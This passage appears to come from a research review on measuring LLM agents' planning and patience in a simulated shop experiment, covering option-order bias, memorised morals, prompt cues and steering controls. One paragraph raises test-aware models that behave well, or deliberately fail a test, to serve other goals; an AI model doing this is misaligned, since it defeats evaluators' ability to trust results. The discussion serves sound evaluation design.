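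One of their comparisons avoids this problem by using only the last round of each game. Nothing comes afterwards, so neither planning nor discounting can affect the choice. The models still earned more money for themselves than their answers to preference tests had predicted, so trouble with planning can't be the only reason for the mismatch. In the shop experiment, a last-week trial would also remove the effects of planning and discounting.

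Planning may consist of more than one ability. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to 1,040 planning questions and found that two abilities explained the results best. One is judging whether an action is possible and what it changes, which resembles causal knowledge. The other is judging which situations an agent can reach and what must happen on the way, which is closer to lookahead. The paper's statistical model multiplies the two chances of success, so an agent with a 90% chance on one and a 30% chance on the other would answer correctly 27% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved judgement of actions but did little for judgement of which situations an agent can reach.

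Measuring only final success hides such differences. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) found that, on short problems, four models failed most often by attempting impossible actions, and recommends checking the plan's properties as well as the result. A good plan can also fail when it is carried out. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) reports that success on the household tasks in ALFWorld rose from 48% to 92% when the program carrying out each plan suited the type of plan. In the shop experiment, researchers should therefore record the agent's stated plan and check whether the agent follows it.

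### How these tests can mislead

Experiments should vary the order of the options, because an agent that always picks the first one looks patient if restocking comes first and short-sighted if the sale does. Small models can come close to this behaviour, as one Qwen3 model did in the investment test. If half the prompts use each order, such an agent scores 50% in every condition, and reporting the two orders separately will reveal the bias. Experiments should also vary the wording and report results for each version separately. Abels and colleagues used one description of each game and one wording of each instruction, so they don't know how much their estimates depend on phrasing.

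A model may also answer by remembering the problem or its usual moral. Rakhsha and colleagues generate new tasks to avoid this, and new shops with random goods, prices and busy seasons would do the same. New numbers aren't enough if the model has learned that patience is the right answer in stories like this one. The shops where the sale is better over ten weeks help detect this, because a model repeating the moral will restock there too.

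Prompts can hint at the wanted answer just by mentioning the future. In one of Arghal and colleagues' grids, there was a key but no door to open. The agent picked up the key in 17% of attempts, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. A table of next month's sales could attract attention in the same way. A control prompt could include an equally long table about later weeks that is irrelevant to the choice. The real tables should cover both options and avoid words such as "investment" or "missed".

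A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in a real shop. Arghal and colleagues note that a system with other goals could behave well, or fail a test on purpose, if that served those goals. Recognition would matter less if it affected all six conditions equally, but a prompt full of exact probabilities looks more like a test than an ordinary request from a shop owner does, so the effect may grow as the researchers add information. Putting every version in the same format, such as a business report, would reduce the problem but not remove it.

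Steering can damage a model's output, as strong steering did in the travel-planning and story experiments. When the model chooses between two options, damage that makes its answers more random pushes the result towards 50%, so a model that used to restock in 30% of shops will seem more far-sighted. If steering works as intended, steering the other way should push the result below 30%. Random directions can serve as a control, as they did for Mráz and Shenk. Researchers should also check that the model can still answer simple questions about the shop. Results from one model may not carry over to others, since *Sparks of Rationality* found that steering models towards sadness affected choices about delayed payments differently in different model families.

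Small open models often stand in for deployed ones in retraining and internal tests. The findings of Huang and colleagues suggest that the two may make the same choice for different reasons. If larger models are better at judging actions but no better at looking ahead, a small model may hold the sale because it misjudges its effects, while a larger one holds it because it doesn't look ahead. Running the six conditions on both models would reveal such a difference and requires only prompts. If the patterns match, the small model is a more reasonable stand-in, although the two could still reach the same choices in different ways.
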